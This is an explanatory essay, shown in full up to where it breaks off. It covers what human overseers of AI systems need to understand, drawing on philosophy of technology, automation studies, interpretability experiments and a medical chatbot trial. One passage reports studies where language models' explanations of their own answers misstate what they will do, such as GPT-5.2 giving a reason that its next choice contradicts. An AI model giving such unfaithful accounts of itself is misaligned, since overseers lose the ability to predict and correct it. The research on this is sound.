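# Operational, design and functional understanding of AI systems: what overseers need to know to supervise, repair and deploy them

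## Three kinds of understanding and the jobs of an overseer

Operational, design and functional understanding are three ways to understand a technology. Operational understanding is the ability to say how a system will perform, and how to handle it, when the conditions of use change. Design understanding is the ability to say how a change in the system's construction would change its behaviour. Functional understanding is the ability to say how well the system's capabilities serve a given purpose. A taxi driver, a mechanic and the owner of a taxi firm could not simply do each other's jobs, because the driver knows how the car brakes on a wet road, the mechanic knows why the brakes have failed, and the owner knows whether that model of car suits the firm's routes.

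The distinction matters for AI because organisations now appoint overseers, people who watch over AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. European Union law requires this for systems it classes as high-risk. An overseer may have quite different jobs: supervising the system while it runs, helping to repair it after a fault, or deciding what to use it for. Guidelines and laws often call for overseers to "understand" the system without specifying which of these jobs the understanding is for.

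### Understanding as an ability

*Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025), published in the philosophy journal Synthese in 2026, builds on the philosopher Henk de Regt's account of scientific understanding. De Regt holds that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations. De Jong and De Haro apply this idea to artefacts, which are designed objects with a function. An artefact is intelligible to a person, in a given context, if that person can recognise what its operation will typically bring about without operating it. For example, an MRI scanner is intelligible to a technician who can say, before scanning anyone, what sort of image a change of settings will produce, but it is not intelligible in this sense to most patients.

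Intelligibility is a precondition for technological understanding, which is the ability to realise an aim by using an artefact. "Using" here includes operating the artefact, designing it and thinking up an application for it. De Jong and De Haro accept the odd consequence that, strictly speaking, a person understands the aim, and "understanding a technology" is a loose way of talking. The definition also sets a hard standard. Physicists understand the quantum effects involved in quantum computing well, but on this account nobody fully understands how to speed up drug discovery with a quantum computer, because no existing machine does it.

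De Jong and De Haro break an artefact down into a physical structure *X*, the phenomenon *P* that the structure produces, and a direct aim *a*, in order to specify what a person might know about it. The ultimate aim, *A*, lies outside the artefact. In a laser, the structure produces stimulated emission of light, the direct aim is a concentrated beam, and the ultimate aim may be to cut steel. The direct aim is often only an approximation to the ultimate one, good enough in the circumstances, so an AI system can fully meet its direct aim and still miss the ultimate one.

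### Three kinds of question about one detector

The three kinds of understanding come from a companion paper, *A Contextual Approach to Technological Understanding and Its Assessment* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025), which distinguishes them by whether the aim and the artefact are fixed in advance or still open. For an operator, both are fixed. A designer has a fixed aim and must come up with the artefact. An innovator looks for new connections between aims and artefacts, so both are open.

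One more case is logically possible, in which someone has an artefact and looks for an aim it could serve. De Jong and De Haro count this as innovation because, in their view, nobody has really settled on an artefact before saying what it is for. One of their examples is the microwave oven, which grew out of radar equipment. The case is common in AI, for example when a company buys access to a general-purpose language model and then looks for a use for it.

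Each kind of understanding has its own what-if questions, which test whether a person knows what would happen if one thing were different. The more of these questions a person can answer correctly, and the more specific the questions are, the greater their understanding.

| Kind of understanding | Aim | Artefact | What-if question that tests it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational | fixed | fixed | What if the conditions of use changed, or the artefact malfunctioned? |
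| Design | fixed | open | What if the artefact had a different construction? |
| Functional | open | open | What if the aim changed, or another artefact served it? |

For example, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic tool that checks head CT scans for haemorrhage (bleeding inside the skull). The tool receives the series of images, the scanner's settings and sometimes a little clinical information. It produces a flag in the radiologist's worklist, a probability score and an overlay marking the suspect region. It flags scans and recommends which to read first on its own, but the radiologist interprets the images, signs the report and may ignore the tool. The paper also lists conditions under which the tool underperforms, including patient movement, changes left by earlier surgery, calcium deposits, and scanners or patient groups unlike those in its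 training data.

In De Jong and De Haro's terms, the direct aim is a correct flag, and the ultimate aim is to get a patient with a bleed treated in time.

Operational questions about the detector are the ones that come up during a radiologist's shift. If the patient moved during the scan, the radiologist should expect more errors and give less weight to a flag or its absence. If the hospital installs a scanner of another make, the error rate may change in a way that no single case reveals, so somebody has to watch for a run of odd results. Images may also fail to reach the server that runs the tool, which Gaube and colleagues include among the possible technical failures. This failure is serious because a scan the tool has never analysed may look the same in the worklist as a scan without a bleed. A radiologist can answer all of these questions without knowing how the tool computes its score.

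Design questions concern changes to the tool itself. Suppose the tool flagged scans at a 30 per cent probability of a bleed instead of 50. It would catch at least as many bleeds and raise at least as many false alarms, and the developer would only need to measure how many. Or suppose the developer added several thousand scans with calcium deposits to the training data. The tool confuses calcium with fresh blood because both look bright on a CT scan, so the developer would hope for fewer false alarms. But the tool might also begin to miss small bleeds, and the developer would probably have to retrain it and measure the result to find out.

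Functional understanding concerns what the hospital wants from the tool. Suppose the hospital stopped using it to reorder the queue and used it to decide who can go home without a radiologist's reading. When the tool only reorders the queue, a missed bleed is diagnosed late, since a radiologist still reads every scan. When it decides who goes home, a missed bleed may never be diagnosed. The detector and its error rate are the same in both uses, but the judgement on it changes. One can also imagine replacing the tool with one that finds slightly fewer bleeds but raises far fewer false alarms. Whether that would be better depends on how many radiologists are on duty and how long a bleeding patient can wait. The example supports De Jong and De Haro's claim that the innovator needs a deeper view of the ultimate aim than the designer or the operator does.

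All three kinds of understanding come in degrees. Driving off-road takes more operational understanding than driving on flat tarmac. An electrical engineer who designs a lift must understand it more deeply than the technician who installs or repairs it, although the technician needs to know more about local conditions. De Jong and De Haro therefore treat repair as drawing on the same kind of understanding as design, but to a lower degree.

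The kinds also overlap. A crane operator has to know how the angle of the slings affects the weight the crane can safely lift, which is engineering knowledge. A user who finds an unforeseen use for a device is innovating. The radiologist who distrusts a flag beside a calcium deposit, and knows why, is using some design understanding to operate the system.

### What "design" means for a trained model

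A designer in De Jong and De Haro's sense chooses a structure because of what it will produce. The engineers behind language models, the systems that power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, do this only indirectly.

A language model takes in a text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The computation is a long chain of simple arithmetic, mostly multiplication and addition. The multipliers, known as weights, typically run into the billions. They start out random, and the first predictions are worthless. During the first stage, pretraining, a training program feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and compares each prediction with the token that really comes next. The standard penalty for a single token is

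loss = −log *p*(correct next token)

With natural logarithms, a model that gave the correct token a probability of 0.01 incurs a penalty of about 4.6. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7. The program then calculates, for every weight *w*, in which direction a tiny change would reduce the penalty, and moves the weight a small step that way:

*w* ← *w* − η · ∂loss/∂*w*

Here η is the step size. In practice, the program averages over many tokens at a time and uses a somewhat refined version of the rule. Over trillions of tokens, these small steps turn random numbers into a system that continues almost any text fluently.

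To turn such a system into a useful assistant, developers train it further, first on sample conversations and then by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer or attempts a task, and a scoring procedure gives the result a number, called the reward signal. The training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward signal may come from people's ratings, from a second model that imitates such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests.

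Engineers choose the texts, the sample conversations, the scoring and the general layout of the network, and they write the training program. But nobody writes the weights or decides what the activations (the numbers the model computes on its way from a text to a prediction) will represent. If the model gives a strange answer to a question about tax law, an engineer cannot open the line of code responsible, because none exists. The haemorrhage detector was presumably made in a similar way, with labelled scans in place of text.

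Design understanding of an AI system can be about its training process, its internals or the software around it. The training process includes the data and rewards that shaped the model, and the question about adding scans with calcium deposits is about this process. The internals are the computation that the model has learned. A question about them would be how the score would change if one suppressed whatever part of the network responds to bright patches near the skull. In the detector, the surrounding software includes the code that prepares the images and the threshold for a flag. In a chatbot, it includes the code that picks a token from the probabilities, adds standing instructions and spreads the work over many servers. Engineers can read and correct this software as they would any other program. People who know one of the three well may know little about the other two.

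This division adds to the account of de Jong and De Haro, who tie their definitions to physical artefacts. They say the account can extend to software but leave the theoretical work for another occasion. Their claim that successful design always demonstrates technological understanding complicates that extension. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, define design more strictly, as specifying which components a system needs and how these work together to produce the outcome. They conclude that training a deep neural network does not count as design.

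The two positions are easier to reconcile once we specify what the engineers understand. A team that trains a good detector has shown that it understands the training process well enough to reach its aim, but not that it can describe the computation that training produced. Speith and colleagues cite an example of what such a description would take, an attempt to reverse engineer a neural network so completely that a person could set its connections by hand.

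### What an overseer has to know

Gaube and colleagues define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and outputs, and intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law requires it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and less severe. Because oversight is deliberate, somebody has to assign the role, train the person and give them a place in the organisation, so a doctor who just happens to notice errors is not yet an overseer.

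The same paper divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects the report on one patient. Systemic oversight looks at many cases over weeks or months and changes the system or the way people use it, for example by retraining a model whose accuracy has drifted. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer, for example, might use patients' reports to insist on retraining. One person can routinely hold roles in several layers, as a radiologist does by overriding a flag and also reporting a pattern of bad flags.

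A single layer of oversight can require all three kinds of understanding, as the detector shows. At the systemic layer, a safety team needs operational understanding across many cases to notice that radiologists have begun to override the tool more often. Retraining the tool takes design understanding. Restricting it to certain groups of patients takes functional understanding, because someone must judge whether it is fit for its purpose. The people who do this work may have different employers. Gaube and colleagues name dependence on the vendor as one of the constraints on systemic oversight in hospitals, so the people who first see a fault may be unable to find its cause.

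Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions for an individual overseer to be effective. The overseer needs causal power, such as a working stop button; self-control, which an exhausted or very bored person may lose; intentions that fit the role; and epistemic access. Epistemic access means sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation in which the overseer has to decide. It covers what the system is doing, what risks exist, which interventions are available, what each would do and which result is best.

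"Sufficient" is deliberately vague, since overseeing a factory robot requires different knowledge from overseeing an admissions tool. But the condition alone therefore doesn't settle which kind of understanding is enough. Most of the items on the list are operational, though deciding which result is best partly involves functional understanding. The list doesn't include the cause of a fault, which someone whose task is to stop a harmful output in time may well not need to know.

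According to Sterz and colleagues, overseers also gain better epistemic access from training in which they encounter the system's errors and from expertise in the task itself. It may also help to show overseers the machine's output only after they have formed their own view, because seeing a score first draws their attention to whatever agrees with it. Time pressure hinders epistemic access, and so does automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's result instead of looking for oneself. This bias becomes more likely as the system becomes more reliable, because it is then reasonable for overseers to attend to something else, and this makes a detector that is nearly always right hard to supervise.

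Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control with regard to it. A hospital that appoints a radiologist to oversee the detector without mentioning its trouble with calcium deposits has not secured effective oversight of that risk, and on this view it cannot fairly blame the radiologist for the resulting errors.

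### A simple matching

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, have divided understanding differently. In *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) distinguish comprehension ("knowing that") from enabledness ("knowing how"), each of which can range from shallow to deep. Native speakers of English choose correctly between "I read" and "I am reading", but most cannot state the rule, so their enabledness is deep and their comprehension shallow. Buschmeier and colleagues doubt that enabledness can become very deep in more complex tasks while comprehension stays shallow, and they argue that the deepest enabledness requires some comprehension. If they are right, there is a limit to how well anyone can handle a complicated AI system without knowing anything about how it works.

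Like De Jong and De Haro, Speith and colleagues treat understanding as a set of abilities, but they count six: recognising what an output means, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening on it, explaining it and designing it. They arrange these in a pyramid, with the more demanding abilities towards the top. An overseer can learn to predict a system just by watching its inputs and outputs, but usually needs to know which variables to change in order to intervene on it.

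People don't always acquire the abilities in the pyramid from the bottom up. Speith and colleagues point out that a person may be able to explain a system but know too little about the subject to assess its output. The engineer who can explain a high haemorrhage score may not know whether the bright patch is blood. They also warn that people can fake an ability by repeating an explanation or making a lucky guess, and recommend asking for predictions over a range of hypothetical cases. This test is much the same as De Jong and De Haro's what-if questions.

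There are already reasons to doubt that each job of an overseer needs just one kind of understanding. The crane operator needs to know some engineering to operate safely. People who judge a technology by its capabilities alone may overlook risks that are visible only at a technical level. De Jong and De Haro raise this objection themselves and partly grant it, but reply that people without a technical background often can't gain that depth of understanding. And with a trained model, it is unclear in advance whether a repairer must understand the training process, the internals or the surrounding software. Still, the simplest matching is that supervision needs operational understanding, repair needs design understanding, and deployment needs functional understanding, and this is definite enough to test against real experiments, faults and audits.

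## Experiments on whether knowing how a system works helps people supervise it

If supervisors need only operational understanding, then teaching them how a system works inside should make little difference to how well they run it. Psychologists tested this idea on simple machines decades before anyone had to oversee a language model. Everyday evidence at the time was mixed. Nearly everyone could place a telephone call without knowing how an exchange worked, and some large makers of word processors left explanations of the machines' inner workings out of their manuals. But many of the mistakes people made with word processors seemed to come from not knowing how the machines worked.

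### A control panel and its wiring

*The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device* (Kieras and Bovair, 1983 technical report; 1984 journal article) describes an experiment in which forty people learned to operate a control panel. The panel had a power switch, a three-position selector, two push buttons and four indicator lights, and a computer simulated the machinery behind it. The task was to make one of the lights flash. Half of the participants learned the operating procedures by rote. The other half first learned how the machinery worked, through a story based on *Star Trek* in which the flashing light meant that a starship's phasers had fired.

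In the story, power flows from the ship to an energy booster and then to a main and a secondary accumulator, which store it. The selector sets which accumulator can discharge into the phasers, and each accumulator has its own firing button. The booster and the main accumulator each have a light that comes on only if that component is working and receiving power. The secondary accumulator has no light. Participants in this group had a diagram on the wall during training, and they had to answer every quiz question correctly before moving on.

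Both groups then learned the same ten procedures, two for normal operation and eight for malfunctions. In some malfunctions, participants could still fire the phasers by switching to the other accumulator. In the rest, the right response was to report a fault and shut the system down. The last row of the table comes from a second experiment, in which ten other people had to work out the procedures for themselves.

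| Measure | Learned by rote | Learned the mechanism first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to learn one procedure | 270 seconds | 194 seconds |
| Correct responses over three tests | 67% | 80% |
| Correct responses one week later | 71% | 78% |
| Short cuts taken one week later, where one existed | 16% | 48% |
| Actions tried per malfunction on first meeting it | 23.1 | 9.2 |

The rote group took significantly longer to learn only three of the ten procedures: the first, and the two that introduced a switch to the other accumulator. On those two, it took two to three times as long. Anyone who has seen the diagram can work out that the secondary accumulator is worth trying if the main one is dead, while someone who hasn't must memorise the extra steps.

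In the second experiment, participants thought aloud as they worked. Those who knew the mechanism found the seven-step main procedure in 7.4 actions on average. Four of the five who did not know the mechanism found the shorter, five-step procedure first, which took them 26 actions. They worked across the panel from left to right and sometimes pressed firing buttons with the power off. Some concluded that the device was random or that the experimenters were changing the rules. With practice they needed no more actions than the other group, though three of the five ran out of time before their performance was stable.

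Kieras and Bovair concluded that knowledge of a mechanism helps only when it lets people infer what to do, and that this knowledge can be quite shallow. The useful facts were which control connects to which component and what has to be true for a light to come on. Participants were not told how an accumulator stores energy and did not need to know. In a follow-up report, *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*, Kieras found that information about the system's overall function and general principles was not important either.

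Teaching people the mechanism also had drawbacks. Learning it took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so it would have saved time overall only after about fifteen procedures. Participants who knew the mechanism were also more likely to decide wrongly that the device could not fire, and to report a fault without pressing the first firing button. This mistake accounted for 28 per cent of their errors, compared with 5 per cent in the rote group.

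In one malfunction, the phasers themselves had failed. The main accumulator's light was on, which meant that power was reaching the accumulator and the fault lay beyond it. People who had learned the mechanism had all the facts they needed to infer that trying the secondary accumulator was pointless, but 80 per cent of them tried it anyway.

Like the panel, the software around an AI model can be drawn as a diagram. A radiologist who has seen the haemorrhage detector's diagram can infer that a missing flag may mean the scan was not analysed. Nobody can yet draw a comparable diagram of everything a large trained network computes.

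### What watching does to knowledge

The people at the panel operated it themselves throughout, whereas the supervisor of an automated system mostly watches. Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that watching erodes the knowledge the supervisor will need in an emergency. She was writing about process plants and flight decks, and drew on earlier studies and experience in industry rather than a new experiment.

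According to Bainbridge, designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to check that the automatic system is working and take over when it isn't. Taking over requires practised control skills, which decline without use, so an experienced operator may lose them after months of monitoring. The operator also needs to know the process well enough to work out a response to an unfamiliar fault. People develop this knowledge only through use and feedback, and they can recall it easily only if they use it often. Operators who learn it from lectures without practical exercises probably won't understand or remember much of it.

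Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up this picture. Someone who suddenly has to take over doesn't have it, and something has usually gone wrong by then, so the job is harder than normal operation. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

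Monitoring is also hard. Even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. A control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control. If a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than people, the operator cannot check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether it looks acceptable.

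Automation bias, a risk that the EU's AI Act names in its rules on human oversight, develops in this setting. Bainbridge held that operators will not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time. Proposed remedies included letting operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or having them practice on a simulator. Such training should teach general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. The most reliable systems may need the most investment in training, since their operators get the least practice on the job. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

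Kieras and Bovair found that participants who knew the mechanism could use it to reconstruct steps they had forgotten. This is somewhat encouraging, but the participants had to remember the mechanism for only a week, while a plant operator might go years before a fault requires that knowledge.

### A price model that people could see inside

A later set of experiments tested knowledge of a mechanism on a statistical model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, which appeared in its final form in 2021, asked 3,800 people recruited online to estimate the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. In most conditions they had help from a model that used a simple formula:

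price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet

Some participants saw this formula and others saw only the price it produced. A second version of the model used eight features, including the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway, and again only some participants saw its formula. All versions gave the same rounded prices for ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

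In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict (*g*), saw its actual prediction (*m*), and then estimated the price themselves (*e*). The difference |*m* − *g*| measures how badly a person predicts the model, and |*m* − *e*| measures how far the person departs from it. Departing from the model was usually a mistake on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but a good overseer would depart from it on unusual ones. The clearest case was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the model's formula adds $700,000 for the second and third bathrooms.

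People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at predicting the model's output. On ordinary apartments, they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature version, although following it more closely would have improved their estimates. On the three-bathroom apartment, people who could see inside the model corrected its inflated price less than people who could not. This result held in the second experiment, which scaled prices down to typical American levels. Participants who saw all eight numbers were the worst at predicting the model's output and estimating the price on ordinary apartments.

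Participants with a model estimated the price of one real one-bedroom, two-bathroom apartment less accurately than participants without a model, presumably because seeing the model's figure raised their own estimates.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why seeing the formula made people worse at catching mistakes. The extra numbers may have distracted them from the apartment's odd layout. Those who could predict the model's output well had also just written down its inflated price, which may have anchored their own estimate. Participants who saw no formula seem to have wrongly assumed that the model would lower its price for the excess bathrooms, so they guessed a lower figure, which happened to help them.

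Two further experiments help separate these reasons. In the third, participants estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model. In the fourth, participants no longer had to guess the model's prediction, but those who saw the formula were again worse at correcting it, so anchoring on that guess cannot be the whole explanation. Some participants in the fourth experiment also saw a message pointing out the unusual number of bathrooms. They corrected the model more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference.

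The participants were lay people doing a short task for a dollar or two, with one kind of model, and experts might behave differently. The researchers, for example, found apartments the model would misprice by looking at its formula and noticing how much a bathroom added to the predicted price. Seeing the internals helped them search for weaknesses in advance, but it hindered participants who were judging one apartment after another.

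### Explanations and errors in recent work

*Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, describes two broad ways to stop people from accepting wrong outputs. One is to make them consider the evidence themselves. The other is to help them understand the system and its reliability, through explanations or statements of confidence. In the apartment experiments, having participants estimate the price first and drawing their attention to the bathrooms are examples of the first approach, and showing them the formula is an example of the second.

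Studies have had mixed results on whether explanations in words help people notice an AI's errors. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested AI help in judging tutors' feedback, cites some studies in which people were misled by explanations that were too complex or unclear about uncertainty, and another in which causal explanations helped people recognise when the AI was wrong. A wrong explanation in both words and pictures can be especially persuasive, but people become more suspicious when the words and pictures conflict. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) also cites work in which easy-to-understand explanations reduced overreliance. These findings fit the apartment experiments fairly well, because in both cases the benefit depends on how much effort the explanation takes to use.

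*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested forms of assistance rather than explanations, but it reported results separately for questions the AI got right and wrong, a distinction that matters to an overseer. It used 122 questions on which the AI had low confidence, 46 of which the AI had answered correctly. One form of assistance, called Top-2, let people see answers from the model. With it, human accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. The paper treats this asymmetry as a sign of overreliance, but it is only indirect evidence, since people did not become less accurate on the questions the AI got wrong.

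Another arrangement gave people parts of the problem to solve without showing them the model's answers. It did not produce the same asymmetry, but on questions the model answered correctly, people scored 25 points lower than with Top-2. Hiding the answer seems to keep people from relying on it, but also to deprive them of help when the answer is right.

### Learning about a model by using it

Most people who use a language model know nothing about how it was built and learn what to expect from the answers they have seen. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people form these expectations. Someone who sees a model solve a college physics problem may expect it to manage elementary mathematics but draw no conclusion about Japanese literature. People use the model where they expect it to do well, so a better model can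 give worse results if it leads them to ask questions it cannot answer.

For example, suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is better on every measure, but a user who has seen it do multivariable calculus may trust it with all mathematics, and so get more wrong answers than a user of the first.

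In a survey, participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. The survey produced 18,972 examples from 79 tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimates, so the researchers looked for pairs that would lead them to. They then trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict when people would revise their beliefs. It did this fairly well, which suggests that people generalise in consistent ways. BERT predicted that a wrong answer would change beliefs more often than a right one.

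To compare eight language models, Vafa and colleagues used a score that rewards confidence in answers that turn out to be right and doubt about answers that turn out to be wrong:

score = *yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the person's belief that the model will answer correctly, *y* is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not, and α is the weight on wrong answers. An α of 99 represents a cautious user, who relies on a model only when at least 99 per cent sure it will be correct. The researchers averaged the score over pairs of questions and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. For users with a 50 per cent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99 per cent threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379.

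Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes are costly, people can become overconfident about the more capable models. The evidence for a reversal is weak, because the gap is 0.013, it rests on 500 sampled pairs of questions, and the beliefs used are BERT's estimates rather than participants' own answers. The level of the scores may matter more than their order. With α at 99, the score is almost entirely the average of 1 − *b* over the questions that the model gets wrong. A score near 0.38 therefore means that people, as BERT represents them, gave the model about a 60 per cent chance of answering those questions correctly. This was true of all eight models, so seeing one answer did little to help people predict where any of them would fail.

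More experience alone may not solve the problem. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they are not. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that tasks hard for humans are also hard for language models. It also cites a study in which access to GPT-4 could make management consultants' work worse on tasks that GPT-4 did badly, even though similar-looking tasks went well.

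This is a weakness in operational understanding itself. A driver who has handled a car on wet roads can predict how it will handle on the next one, because its behaviour varies smoothly with the conditions. But a language model can follow players swapping positions in one football puzzle and fail on another with almost the same wording, as Llama-2 did in an example from Vafa and colleagues.

### Asking the model to explain itself

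A user can ask a language model, unlike a control panel, which tasks it can do, but the answers are not very reliable. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that the models it tested were overconfident about this and remained so after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less overconfident.

Asking a model why it gave a particular answer may work better. Researchers test this with what-if questions much like De Jong and De Haro's. An observer sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the model's explanation is informative, the observer should predict better with it than without it.

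Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. In one task, a model decides from a short profile whether a patient has heart disease and explains its decision. Five other language models then predict what it will say about another patient whose profile differs in at most two features. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

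gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of errors eliminated, so a rise in accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent is a gain of 20 per cent. Over 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations from every model helped, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. Accuracy itself rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points.

Much of this help didn't depend on the model's knowledge of itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain fell only from 30.2 to 28.0 per cent, and the largest fall for any family was 4.3 points. A model's own explanation carried some extra information, but an observer could get most of the benefit from another capable model's account of what would make the answer reasonable.

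In 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five observers to the wrong prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car drive on into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car drive on and explained that it would not intervene when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men. An overseer who believed the explanation would have expected it to let the car drive on again. A model's stated reasons can also differ from its computation in ways that are harder to see.

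The observers in that study were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people, who predicted GPT-4's answers to variations on yes-or-no questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy amounts to about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, and accuracy fell slightly for one type of question, although the abstract describes the improvement as consistent. The much larger rise in confidence is a warning sign for oversight, because a more confident person has less reason to check.

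The participants' comments show that explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. When an explanation contained a plausible detail that did not affect the model's next answer, some participants abandoned a correct prediction. Language models were also poor substitutes for people in this test. The model acting as observer agreed with the human predictions only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected by chance. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured may therefore not carry over to human overseers.

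How much explanations help also depends on the task. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations helped users predict a model's news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) studied explanations of unusual behaviour and mistakes on open-ended prompts, which are closer to what an overseer faces than routine classifications. Explanations from a small and a very large Qwen model did not help other models predict what the Qwen models would do. The researchers then trained the Qwen models to explain themselves better. The new explanations helped weak observers but made strong ones less accurate, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

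### When knowledge of the mechanism is worth having

A fact about a system's design is worth learning for a supervisor if it would change what they do in a case they may meet. Two such facts are that the haemorrhage detector has trouble with calcium and that either accumulator can fire the phasers. The price that the apartment formula assigns to a bathroom is useful mainly to someone with time to work out which apartments the formula will misprice. That person can then warn the supervisor about apartments with too many bathrooms, which is easier to use than the formula.

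It also matters when supervisors learn how a system works. Those who learn the mechanism before they start work can use that knowledge when an established procedure fails, but a description of it shown beside every case competes with the case for their attention. A sensible arrangement would be for supervisors to form their own view first, see an alert when an input is unusual, and open the details of the model only when they want them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest all three measures, but only as ideas for further testing.

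Supervisors therefore need to understand only a small, carefully chosen part of a system's design. Someone else usually has to choose that part, which is difficult when the system is a language model, because nobody could tell from a list of its weights which questions it will get wrong. The model's own explanations are unreliable, especially for the unusual behaviour that an overseer most needs to anticipate. Developers can instead test the model for failures and give supervisors specific warnings. Supervisors would still need regular practice with cases where a warning applies, or they may have forgotten it by the time it matters.

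## Judging fitness for purpose: medical chatbots and a sepsis alarm

Good warnings about where a system fails are of little use if the system was the wrong choice for the job. Choosing well takes functional understanding, which lets people assess what De Jong and De Haro call "fitness for purpose". Two medical technologies show how easily people misjudge it. Language models had passed medical exams before researchers tested them with members of the public who needed medical advice. Hundreds of US hospitals had installed an alarm for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, before outside researchers found that the alarm missed most cases.

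### A trial of chatbots as medical assistants

Health services are interested in chatbots as a first point of contact for patients. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested large language models (LLMs) in this role in a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). The trial, led from the University of Oxford, ran from August to October 2024.

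Participants read a description of a health problem, written as though it were happening to them. They then chose the health service they needed, on a five-point scale from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they thought relevant. Each participant did this for up to two of ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage (a bleed around the brain). Three doctors revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right service for each. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Participants needed to name only one condition on the combined list to be marked correct.

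The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups and collected 600 responses from each. Three groups had to consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ at least once. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

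| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right service |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. Fewer than 34.5 per cent of the chatbot users named one, so the figure for the control group was at most about 48 per cent. The two did not differ significantly in choosing the right service, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was.

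### Where the information was lost

The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between participants and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of conversations, compared with 95 per cent when they had the full scenario, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The share of participants who named a relevant condition in their final answer was at least another 34 points lower.

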